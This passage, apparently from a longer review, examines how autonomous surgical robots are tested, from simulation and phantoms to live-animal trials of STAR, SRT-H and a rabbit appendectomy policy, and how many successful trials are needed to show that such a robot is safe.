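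At NASA, Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions in a prototype system for keeping aircraft apart (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another, which could help developers compare an updated policy with the previous one. Corso, Du and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars and found that it tends to produce accidents that no driver could have avoided, and to repeat the same kinds of failure (*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, 2019). They found a wider variety of failures by building knowledge of driving into the reward.

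Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, maps failures across a range of fixed conditions instead of searching for a sequence of events. Kim, who works for the company AgentAI, tested industrial robot arms that pick up and place objects. For one arm, the first stage was 10,000 simulated attempts that varied eight conditions, including the object's weight, size and friction and the number of obstacles. The sampling method divides each continuous range into equal slices and draws from every slice, so it leaves no large gaps. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of these attempts.

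For the second stage, Kim divided each continuous range into ten bins and kept those in which the arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Kim then ran another 10,000 attempts in the region where the kept ranges overlapped, with extra attempts on heavy, slippery objects, and fitted a formula for the boundary between success and failure. By this formula, the arm has an even chance of success with a 0.5 kg object when the friction coefficient is about 0.56, and with a 1 kg object when it is about 0.82. All 30,000 attempts, including 10,000 with a second arm, took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

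The second stage improved the predictions only a little. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the fitted model predicted a higher risk for the failed one 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% after the first stage alone. Surgery would also need a different target, because Kim's method concentrates on conditions in which the robot fails about half the time. A surgical team needs to find the conditions in which a robot that almost always succeeds begins to fail once in a few hundred attempts.

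ROBOGATE's results also show that a high score in one simulator does not guarantee success in another. GR00T N1.6, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA, succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in the simulator for which Kim had trained it, but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios. Six other learned models also scored zero, while a conventional programmed controller completed all 68. The learned models may have failed partly because of a mismatch with the new simulator's cameras or controls.

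No published study appears to have used adaptive stress testing or ROBOGATE on surgical robots. The nearest surgical equivalent is fault injection, in which engineers specify the faults themselves. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) applied fault injection to a simulated Raven II, a research robot, as it moved a block to a receptacle. Errors in the gripper's angle made the robot drop the block more than 90% of the time if they lasted long enough, but shorter errors of the same size rarely caused any failure.

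There is some evidence from outside surgery that automated searches find real problems. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports a trial at the robot maker ANYbotics in which staff recognised the simulated failures as ones they had seen on their real robots. But navigation around solid obstacles is easier to simulate than surgery. In a soft-tissue simulator, a program rewarded for finding failures could easily find ones caused by the simulator's own faults, so engineers would have to reproduce each important failure on a phantom or real tissue.

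### Phantoms and bench measurements

Bench tests use a real robot, with real cables, cameras and delays, on a substitute for the patient. Nagy and Haidegger grade test environments from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers training boards, and level 2 covers simple silicone models. Level 3 covers realistic but rigid surroundings, such as bone, level 4 covers realistic soft tissue, and level 5 adds the movements and changes of a living body. Performance can drop sharply from one level to a higher one. Chen and colleagues' policy usually picked up a needle from a suture pad, at level 2, but almost always failed on pig organs, at level 4.

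Engineers usually measure accuracy by tracking the instrument's tip with an external system and comparing its position with the commanded one. Nagy and Haidegger recommend measuring this end-to-end error as well as the accuracy of individual parts, because small errors in the camera, the arm and the calibration can combine at the tip. Researchers can measure latency by filming the operator's hand and the instrument together and timing the delay between their movements. Force sensors can go in the instrument or beneath the phantom, but instruments have little room for them and must withstand sterilisation.

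Task time is easy to record but is a less useful measure of a robot than of a surgeon, whose hesitation often reflects inexperience. Smoothness and distance travelled are also less useful for robots, because a programmer can change them without improving the operation. Nagy and Haidegger give higher ratings to success rate, accuracy, force and how quickly the robot reacts to an unexpected event. They also recommend causing such events deliberately, for example by making the robot drop an object, and testing how safely it hands control back to a surgeon. Researchers rarely test this handover.

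A weighted error score adds up penalties for different mistakes, perhaps 5 points for dropping an object and 3 for a collision. The score therefore depends on a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters.

### Which tests suit robotic clot removal?

The choice of measurements matters most when several groups are trying to automate the same operation. In 2024, an international taskforce called START set out to agree on tests for robotic thrombectomy. In *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*, Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe how 22 experts answered three rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The panel adopted a recommendation when at least 80% of those with an opinion agreed.

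| Type of test | What the model should include | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Realistic, flexible and diseased vessels, with blood flow and a pulse | Success rate, wrong turns and other failures, handling errors, time, contact forces, deviation of the catheter's tip from the centreline of the vessel, X-ray time |
| Phantom | The same | The same except X-ray time, plus path length and the speed of the instrument's tip |
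| Ex vivo, mainly human cadavers | Realistic, flexible and diseased vessels, with blood flow | Success rate, failures, handling errors, time, contact forces, X-ray time |
| Live animal | Realistic, flexible and diseased vessels | Restored blood flow, torn or punctured vessels, bleeding in the skull, clot fragments that travel onward, failed procedures |

The panel accepted that few laboratories could do all this at the start. It proposed beginning with simple models that need only realistic vessel shapes, then adding flexible walls, and finally blood flow, a pulse and disease. Every panellist who gave an opinion considered success rate important in simulation, phantom and ex vivo tests. Most of the panel were academic researchers and 82% were European, so their agreement may not reflect the priorities of manufacturers or of hospitals outside Europe.

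Force is the weakest part of the scheme. The panel wanted it measured in every test before those on live animals, but the START statement acknowledges that there is no agreed limit for excessive force, because there is no meaningful way to measure forces in patients and relate them to harm. It suggests comparing the robot's forces with an expert's, although no suitable method exists yet. It also calls for research into how forces on the bench relate to punctures and bleeding in living subjects. Without that research, a low force in a phantom is encouraging but cannot be used to estimate the risk to a patient.

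### How many studies stop at phantoms?

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, for example by moving the endoscope or holding tissue. Of these, 62% used phantoms, 19% used simulation and 19% used ex vivo tissue. None involved live animals or patients.

These percentages cover only part of the field. Colan and colleagues looked for studies that reported on surgeons' experience or performance, and excluded 41 papers for not reporting on human factors. They also left out robots designed to operate by themselves. About 70% of the included studies concerned moving the endoscope, which is less dangerous than cutting. Still, the review suggests that much of the evidence that autonomous assistants save time or reduce a surgeon's workload comes from tests on artificial tissue.

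### A humanoid robot from bench to live pigs

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California San Diego, shows what each further stage of testing can add. The study tested a Unitree G1, a fairly cheap general-purpose humanoid, holding keyhole instruments made for human hands. A person teleoperated the robot throughout, so the study tested the hardware and its control software rather than an autonomous policy. A da Vinci's arms mechanically keep each instrument pivoting at its port, where it enters the body, but the humanoid's software had to locate each port with a camera and calculate movements that kept the instrument pivoting there.

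On the bench, the delay between the operator's hand and the instrument was about 156 milliseconds, slightly above the 150 that the researchers cite as desirable. When the robot traced straight lines and circles, the instrument's tip strayed from a straight line by 1.3 mm on average (root mean square) and from a circle 80 mm across by 10.4 mm. Surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 mm. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the instruments, whose dimensions they had to measure by hand, and to small errors in locating the port, which grow along the length of the instrument.

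Both figures measure the shape of the path better than its position. To avoid errors in lining up the tracking system with the robot, the researchers compared each path with the line or circle that fitted it best, so a straight line drawn 5 mm to one side of its target would still have scored well.

In the next stage, people controlled the humanoid. Six surgeons and 12 novices moved rubber rings between pegs using the humanoid, a da Vinci research robot and hand-held instruments. In a separate test, 13 surgeons transferred pegs using the humanoid, hand-held instruments and a da Vinci Xi, a model used in hospitals.

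| Average result | Hand instruments | Humanoid | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings: time | 64 s | 75 s | 43 s |
| Rings: weighted error (lower is better) | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Pegs: time | 878 s | 560 s | 118 s |
| Pegs: combined score out of 100 | 70 | 85 | 98 |

In the ring task, the humanoid and the surgical robot had almost the same weighted error, but their users made different mistakes. On average, participants dropped 1.1 rings and had 3.3 collisions with the humanoid, compared with 0.3 drops and 7.4 collisions with the surgical robot. The surgical robot would have had the lower error if drops had carried a heavier penalty.

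The combined score for the peg task also makes the performance gap between the humanoid and the da Vinci look smaller than it was. The researchers scaled time and errors between the best and worst results in the study, so a few very slow attempts pushed most other scores towards 100. The humanoid took almost five times as long as the da Vinci, and its average time was well over the exercise's usual 300-second limit.

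In the tests with people, the six surgeons had their lowest weighted error in the ring task when using the humanoid. Operators could compensate for much of the inaccuracy found on the bench by watching the instrument on a screen and correcting it. An autonomous policy on the same robot would have to make those corrections itself. The training boxes also held the pivot points still, so these tests could not show how the robot would cope with a moving body wall.

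A senior surgeon used the humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs, while a person at the bedside handled the camera and retraction most of the time. Breathing moved the ports, and the robot's base drifted slightly. The software smoothed its estimates of the pivot positions, and the team stopped to recalibrate when the drift became large. The researchers did not report how large the drift was. They had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second. The robot also overheated at times, and its limited strength and reach forced the surgeon to be more vigilant.

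The surgeon spent 56 minutes actively controlling the robot in the first operation and 32 in the second. Neither operation required a switch to conventional surgery. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. The team clipped the duct and artery with hand-held instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot, so the study did not test the humanoid on one of the most dangerous steps. Four members of the surgical team rated the robot's readiness for clinical use at an average of 2.5 out of 5.

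## What have autonomous robots done on animal organs and in live animals?

A surgeon controlled the humanoid robot throughout both of its gallbladder operations on pigs. Since at least 2016, other research robots have moved their own instruments in live animals. They have usually performed one part of an operation, while people prepared the tissue, loaded the instruments or corrected mistakes. The amount of human help has varied widely, so a success rate means little unless the amount of help is reported with it.

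### STAR sews bowel in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews the two ends of a cut bowel back together, a procedure called anastomosis. Surgeons in the United States perform well over a million anastomoses a year. The stitches must be tight and evenly spaced, or the bowel can leak.

The 2016 version of STAR worked on bowel that the research team had lifted out of the pig's body and held still. As Strickland reported in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, people first placed fluorescent markers in the tissue. A near-infrared camera tracked the markers while a 3D camera recorded the whole surgical field. The robot then planned its stitches and adjusted the plan as the tissue moved. The team had programmed its sewing technique, based on physics and on what expert surgeons agreed was best, rather than having it learn from recordings.

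STAR's stitches were more consistent and more resistant to leaks than those of experienced surgeons performing the same task. But the researchers helped in about 40% of the robot's trials, for example by holding the thread. Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington, told Strickland that surgical staplers can join bowel in seconds, which raises the question of whether the robot is worth using. He also said that the robot relied on markers placed by people, which limits its autonomy because people had already found the important places on the bowel for it.

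Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, moved the work inside the abdomen. Threads through the body wall held the bowel up, but it still rose and fell with each breath. One robot arm held a motorised suturing tool and another held an endoscope with both kinds of camera. The procedure went like this:

1. The operator started the planning software, and a neural network watched the markers until the bowel stopped moving between breaths.
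2. The robot scanned the bowel and proposed two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where a tight seal is harder to achieve. It discarded plans in which it expected the tool to collide with tissue.
3. The operator chose a plan.
4. The robot placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
5. The robot scanned the bowel again. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm from the plan, it asked the operator to start and approve a new one.
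6. If a stitch missed or failed to catch both layers of tissue, the operator adjusted the tool's position slightly and repeated it.

STAR used machine learning to decide when to act, but not how to sew. The network that detected breathing was trained on 9,294 labelled examples, all recorded during operations on pigs. It was right in 91.5% of tests on artificial bowel and 90% of 60 samples from four live pigs. A conventional method, which measured how much the image changed between frames, was right in only 58% of the live samples.

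On artificial bowel, STAR completed five anastomoses, and surgeons completed four with hand-held keyhole instruments and four with a da Vinci. The robot's stitching was more consistent and accurate than the surgeons' with either method. Saeidi and colleagues report the same advantage in live pigs, which they kept alive for a week after surgery. The tests on artificial bowel were still needed because some measurements can't be made once the tissue has healed.

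The new version also needed less help. STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing task autonomously, whereas in 2016 it had completed 57.8% of stitches without adjustment. A later review, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, gives a lower figure for the live pigs alone, with 66.28% of stitches correct at the first attempt. At that rate, an operator supervising a 20-stitch join would have to correct about seven stitches.

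STAR followed a fixed sequence of actions, but it recalculated the positions of the stitches when the bowel moved. Johns Hopkins University was therefore only partly fair when, announcing its next robot, it described STAR as following a "rigid, predetermined surgical plan" (Neuroscience News, *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*). STAR's main limitation was that engineers had to anticipate each kind of event and write a response to it.

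### SRT-H clips and cuts on pig gallbladders

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical introduced SRT-H, which performs one stage of gallbladder removal without markers or a programmed path. It runs on a da Vinci research robot. The cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The robot closes each tube with three clips and then cuts it.

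*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders and last about 20 hours. Two research assistants, not surgeons, recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them.

The researchers divided the stage into 17 tasks. One is grasping the gallbladder, six are placing clips and two are cutting. In the other eight, the instrument returns to its starting position so that someone can load a clip or change the tool. These eight tasks, almost half the total, are movements away from the tissue and are presumably easier than the rest.

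A tube can be cut only once, so the research assistants mostly rehearsed, using clips that did not lock and stopping the scissors before the blades met the tissue. Only the last repetition on each tube included a real cut, so the 34 gallbladders could have supplied at most 68 real cuts among the thousands of demonstrations. For the rehearsed cuts, the researchers edited the recorded jaw angle so that the scissors appeared to close fully. The training data therefore contained many examples of reaching the right place but few of how tissue behaves when it is cut.

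To make use of the recorded corrections of deliberate mistakes, SRT-H has two connected policies. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy looks at the five most recent endoscope images every three seconds and produces three outputs:

- the current task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube;
- a correction flag, which is on if the robot needs to fix a mistake;
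- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, chosen from 18 types of movement.

The low-level policy receives the task if the flag is off and the corrective instruction if it is on. It combines this with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments, then outputs about two seconds of movement. For example, if the clip applier overshoots the tube, the high-level policy can turn on the flag and issue an instruction to move the arm back. Once the clip applier is in a better position, the flag turns off and clipping resumes.

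The high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time and chose the right correction 70% of the time. A wrong correction often matters little because the policy can choose again three seconds later, unless the scissors have already closed.

The researchers tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It completed all 17 tasks on every one, and nobody intervened. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per gallbladder. The robot missed a grasp, overshot a tube and once reached for both tubes at the same time, but recovered in each case. Its perfect score therefore depended heavily on correcting errors before they compounded across the 17 tasks. Eight successes are too few to rule out a failure rate far too high for patients.

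The researchers ran ablations, removing one feature at a time and repeating the test, to find out which parts of the design mattered. They tested the robot without corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, without extra training of the high-level policy on corrections gathered while the robot was running, and with a single policy instead of the two-level design. They compared success, time and recovery. The journal version of SRT-H reports that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from poor positions.

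The researchers also compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon. Both used instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue. The robot moved less and more smoothly but took about 41% longer. In another demonstration, the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. The dye changed the colour of the scene but did not hide the tubes, as blood from a cut artery could.

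ZME Science's title overstates the result. SRT-H performed only the clipping and cutting steps of the operation, and people loaded its clips and exchanged its tools. The organs also had no heartbeat, breathing or blood flow. Hansen and colleagues report that, in the training set-up, people first separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue until both were clearly visible, which is itself a difficult part of the operation. A third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking out.

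The research team excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as a duct and artery that crossed or an artery that branched. A surgeon cannot exclude a patient for this reason once the operation has begun. The cameras also add bulk to the instruments, which must pass through a narrow incision in a patient. In the laboratory, the instruments reached the organ through an open frame.

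Axel Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer who led the work, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could stop it and finish the operation by hand. No trial required a surgeon to step in, so the experiment did not test whether the surgeon would notice a problem in time or could take over smoothly.

### From a simulator to a live pig in Hong Kong

SRT-H needed thousands of demonstrations for a single stage of one operation. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) avoided robot demonstrations by training policies through reinforcement learning in a simulator called SurRoL. CUHK (2025) announced that these policies had worked in a live animal without further training on a real robot.

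Simulated tissue looks and moves differently from real tissue, so a policy trained directly on simulated images would probably fail in an animal. The CUHK system limits this problem by dividing the work into four parts, listed in CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation*. First, large vision networks identify the objects in the endoscope image and estimate their depth. A second program converts the result into a short physical description of the scene. The learned policy calculates the robot's movement from this description, so it does not need to interpret the image. Finally, a conventional controller compares the instrument with its target in the live image and corrects the movement as it happens.

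MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery* describes tests of the Sentire, a commercial keyhole surgery robot made by Cornerstone Robotics. The team tested it first on pig stomachs that still had their arteries, then in one live pig weighing about 30 kg. The robot used only its own stereo endoscope, with no markers on the tissue or cameras on the instruments. In the live pig, it pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel while people supervised.

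The experiment is good evidence that movements learned in simulation can work in a living body, but much less evidence that they work reliably. CUHK calls the tests successful and the performance stable under different lighting, but its announcements don't include the number of attempts or failures, and all the live results came from one animal. The word "clinical" in MedTech Spectrum's title is misleading, since no patient took part.

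The three tasks were short and separate, and the surgeon remained responsible for the operation as a whole. Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who led the animal tests, described the system to CUHK as a "third hand" for routine work. Pulling tissue aside and fetching gauze suit this role well because a failed attempt usually only causes a delay. Clipping a vessel is riskier because a misplaced clip can leave the vessel open or close the wrong one.

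### Choosing a policy for appendix removal in rabbits

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported the most detailed live-animal test of a learned policy so far. Their robot used two general-purpose arms to remove the appendix from live rabbits, and the policy controlled the electric current that cut the tissue. The researchers believe no learned policy had previously done this in a living animal.

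The demonstrations came from ordinary keyhole surgery, without a surgical robot. The researchers clipped a small sensor unit to the shaft of each hand-held instrument, outside the body. It recorded the instrument's angle, its depth and how far its jaws were open while the surgeon worked as usual. In the first round, two surgeons recorded 533 demonstrations on two dead rabbits, totalling 74 minutes.

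Yee and colleagues used these recordings to train 31 versions of the policy. To choose among them, they tested each version in 16 simulated runs of 15 seconds each. A run counted as a violation if the instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its pivot point at the incision. A run counted as a full approach if the robot lifted the appendix, brought the second instrument to the right place and closed its jaws on the tissue, all without a violation.

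Both measures were necessary because a robot that does nothing commits no violations. GR00T-H, the large medical-robot model, had violations in only 12% of runs but never completed an approach. The researchers tried 24 saved versions, and none closed the robot's jaws on the tissue.

DINOv3, the network that processed the endoscope images, had already learned from a huge collection of images. The most informative comparison was between leaving it unchanged and retraining some of its last few blocks of layers on the surgical recordings.

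| Blocks retrained | Offline error | Violations at the incision | Full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

With each additional block, the policy's predictions matched the surgeons' recorded movements more closely, but violations rose from 6% of runs to 69%. A developer who chose the version with the lowest offline error would have picked the one in the table with violations in the most runs. The more heavily retrained versions probably performed worse from positions created by their own mistakes, and offline error does not measure this.

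In other comparisons, too, a lower offline error did not mean better performance. ResNet-18, an older image network, had a lower offline error than the unaltered DINOv3 but caused violations in 88% of runs. When the researchers left the sensor timing fault in the training data, offline error improved from 0.148 to 0.138, but the policy then usually failed to lift the appendix. Some settings had large effects that offline error could not measure. The chosen policy normally carried out three movements before looking again and making a new plan. When it did this after every movement, violations rose from 19% to 69%.

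Each percentage comes from only 16 runs. The 6% and 69% figures represent one violation and 11, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for choosing the winning version is weaker. It completed 13 full approaches and the version with no retraining completed seven, but a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The winner's score is also likely to be partly luck, because it was the best of 31 candidates.

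The researchers next ran the winning policy on a real robot with a dead rabbit. Over 15 sessions totaling about 18 minutes, it committed no violations, and the pivot error never exceeded 0.23 mm. The simulator had predicted worse results for this policy. The other 30 versions never ran on the real robot, so the experiment can't show whether the simulator ranked them correctly.

### Three of four live appendectomies

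For the live operations, the surgeon recorded new demonstrations on four live rabbits. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes, and they retrained the chosen design from scratch.

The researchers no longer trusted offline error, so before the live operations they tested how the policy handled particular events in recordings it had not seen, and set a pass mark for each. The policy had to detect every closing of the jaws. It was allowed to switch on the current at the wrong time in at most 5% of cases, and did so in 1.9%. It was allowed to miss the right time in at most 30% of cases, and missed it in 3.2%.

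The robot also had an interlock that blocked current unless five conditions held: the policy's request for current was strong enough, the request came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's switch allowed it.

The researchers ran the policy on four other live rabbits in a single day. For each rabbit, the surgeon put the instruments in place, checked their starting positions and handed over control. The surgeon also pressed a key to indicate the current phase of the operation to the policy, and could take back control at any time.

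| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest pivot error | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |

In the three successful operations, the policy ran continuously from approaching the appendix to cutting it, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. The cutting jaws were closed in every sample recorded while the current was on. The pivot error stayed well below 5 mm, the limit at which the robot would have stopped. It exceeded 5 mm at other times that day, but only while a person was teleoperating the robot. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

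In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed the policy control of the left arm when the arm was awkwardly positioned, close to its joint limits. A separate safety controller stopped the arm before the policy could move it, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller rather than the policy, which is fair because the policy succeeded every time it acted. For a patient, the relevant figure would be three out of four, because the patient depends on the whole system. The controller also worked as it should, since stopping before the arm touches tissue is about the safest way for a robot to fail.

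The three successful runs show that the method can work, but they total about 66 seconds of autonomous surgery, which is too little time for uncommon problems to appear.

### Why the surgeon had to set the phase

The policy's input covered only the latest 0.2 seconds of the operation, too little to show what had already happened. An image of the grasper beside the appendix might come from just before the grasp or just after the robot let go. The researchers therefore added an input that named the current phase: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting.

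A separate network was supposed to supply this input from the video. During the live operations, its phase labels matched the surgeon's on only 24.6% of the policy's steps, about the same as random guessing among four phases. In the simulator, a poor phase predictor had cut the share of full approaches from 81% to 25%, so the surgeon's key presses were probably essential to the three successes.

In the IEC's terms, the machine generated and executed the movements, while the surgeon monitored the operation and selected each phase. This made the system less autonomous than SRT-H, which chose its own tasks, even though the rabbit policy operated in a live animal and cut with electric current. Besides the surgeon's selection, the policy still received estimates from the unreliable network of how far the current phase had progressed and when the next would begin.

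### What changed between dead and living tissue?

The phase predictor failed on the dead rabbit before the live operations, so living tissue cannot fully explain its failures. On the real robot, it usually jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. The real robot's images differed from the training images, and Yee and colleagues attribute the later failure to the endoscope used in the live operations.

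The task changed in the live animals. With the dead rabbits, the surgeons practised inside a training box and divided the appendix mechanically. In the live animals, the instruments passed through the abdominal wall, and a dissector with electric current replaced the cutter. The surgeon also moved at up to 110 mm per second, but the robot's controller allowed only 50, so the researchers had to adjust the timing of the policy's commands.

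The practice on dead tissue was of little use for training. Yee and colleagues trained some policies from scratch on the live recordings and others that had first learned from the dead rabbits. The earlier training reduced offline error from 1.413 to 1.221 when only a quarter of the live recordings were used, but made almost no difference with half or all of them. Policies of both kinds passed the same tests at every stage.

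Yee and colleagues' evidence shows that recordings from dead animals add little once many from live animals are available. This suggests, but does not prove, their conclusion that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. Proving it would require running a policy trained only on dead tissue in a live rabbit to see whether it failed. The comparison also relied on recordings, and its measures included the offline error that had been so misleading in the simulator. The CUHK policies, which had trained on no real tissue, still completed three simpler tasks in a live pig.

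STAR's results suggest that living tissue also makes programmed robots less accurate. Its breathing detector worked almost as well in live pigs as on artificial bowel, but about a third of its stitches in the pigs needed another attempt. Detecting when the bowel stops moving does not solve the other problems of operating in a living abdomen, which include moisture, poor visibility and instruments that bend under load.

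Tests on dead tissue are still useful for finding faults before a live animal is at risk. In the rabbit study, they showed that the phase predictor was weak in time for the surgeon to take over that task. They also confirmed that the arms could pivot safely at the incision.

### An assistant for a whole operation

The autonomous robots in these experiments worked for a few seconds or minutes at a time. Other teams have automated steps of hernia repair, dissection around the cystic duct and injections into the retina in live animals. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) automated a less dangerous job for an entire operation. Their robot held and moved the endoscope while a surgeon removed a pig's kidney with hand-held instruments.

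Surgeons do not always want the instruments in the middle of the picture, where a simple robot camera holder keeps them. Gao and colleagues tracked surgeons' eyes and found that surgeons looked close to the tips of scissors and clip appliers, but often far from a grasper that was only holding tissue aside. While exposing and cutting the main vessels, surgeons kept watching the vessels even as the instruments moved.

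The robot's software uses a neural network to identify the phase of the operation, the tissues in view, and what each instrument is doing to which tissue. Explicit rules, based on the eye-tracking results, then determine whether the camera should move. The camera follows the cutting instrument during close dissection and keeps a wider, steadier view while the surgeon pushes bowel out of the way. Each camera movement can be traced to a rule and to what the network identified.

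A surgeon with 27 years of experience removed a kidney from the first pig in 16.2 minutes. The robot controlled the camera without human help for 90.8% of that time, and people intervened only to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35.4 minutes on a second pig. The robot controlled the camera without help for 76.6% of that operation, and people had to correct the view four times.

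The researchers then had a human assistant hold the camera for the removal of the second pig's other kidney. The robot kept the instruments nearer the centre of the picture than the assistant did, and its picture was steadier in a short matched sample. Surgeons also reported less mental and physical effort with the robot. The operations took longer with the robot, however. Gao and colleagues give 25.8 minutes with the robot and 21.0 with the human assistant, but 25.8 is the average of the two robot-assisted operations, one of which was done by the more experienced surgeon. In the pig that had both kinds of assistance, the operation took 35.4 minutes with the robot, about 69% longer than the 21.0 minutes with the person. One pair of operations cannot show how much of this difference the robot caused, especially as the bowel swelled and fluid leaked during the slower one.

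The swollen bowel also caused the robot's most serious error. The bowel looked like connective tissue, which the researchers had labelled in their training images as part of the omentum, a fatty sheet in the abdomen. When the surgeon used an ultrasonic scalpel to hold the bowel steady, the network misclassified this as cutting omentum. The software was designed to ignore brief mistakes, but this one lasted too long. The robot moved the endoscope in for a closer view, and it touched the bowel several times and dirtied its lens. Someone had to clean the lens before the operation could continue. The researchers found no injury from the contact.

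## How many successful trials would show that a robot is safe?

Gao and colleagues would have found no serious errors if they had tested their camera robot on only the first pig. A longer run without failures is stronger evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much stronger.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot fails in a proportion p of operations, and the result of one operation does not affect the next. Its chance of completing n operations in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that failed half the time would have a 1 in 256 chance of completing eight in a row, so eight successes are strong evidence against a failure rate that high. They are weak evidence against a failure rate of 10%, because a robot with that rate would have a 43% chance of completing all eight.

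When a robot succeeds in all n trials, researchers usually calculate the failure rate p at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For n = 8, p is about 31%, so SRT-H's success on all eight gallbladders is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 69%.

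The 95% means that if researchers applied this method to many robots, the true failure rate would lie within the calculated limit at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of having a failure rate within the limit, because that chance would also depend on what people knew about the robot before the test.

For longer runs, the limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major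 blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The rule overstates the limit for short runs, giving 15% instead of 14% for 20 trials and 38% instead of 31% for eight.

When some trials fail, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. The rabbit robot completed three operations out of four. A robot with a true success rate of 19% would do at least that well 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.4% would do no better 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result is consistent with a robot that fails most operations or one that almost never fails.

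### Does it help to count tasks?

SRT-H carried out 17 tasks on each gallbladder, or 136 in all, without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate per task is at most about 2.2%. A whole operation needs all 17 tasks to succeed, so its success rate could be as low as 0.978¹⁷, or about 69%. This gives the same 31% limit on the failure rate per operation as before.

If the tasks are independent and succeed with probabilities p₁ to p₁₇, the chance of eight perfect operations is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₇)⁸. The product in brackets is the success rate for a whole operation, so dividing the operation into more tasks doesn't change the limit.

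The 2.2% figure is also too low for the dangerous tasks. Eight of the 17 tasks only return an instrument to its starting position. The robot made each of its two cuts just eight times, so the limit for either cut alone is still 31%.

### How many operations would match a surgeon?

The most feared technical error in gallbladder removal is injury to the bile duct, which usually happens when the surgeon mistakes the main duct from the liver for the small one leading to the gallbladder. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies and found 18,259 injuries in about 6.5 million operations, or 0.28%. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) used more recent records, of operations on Americans aged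 66 and over between 2010 and 2021, and counted only injuries that needed surgical repair within a year.

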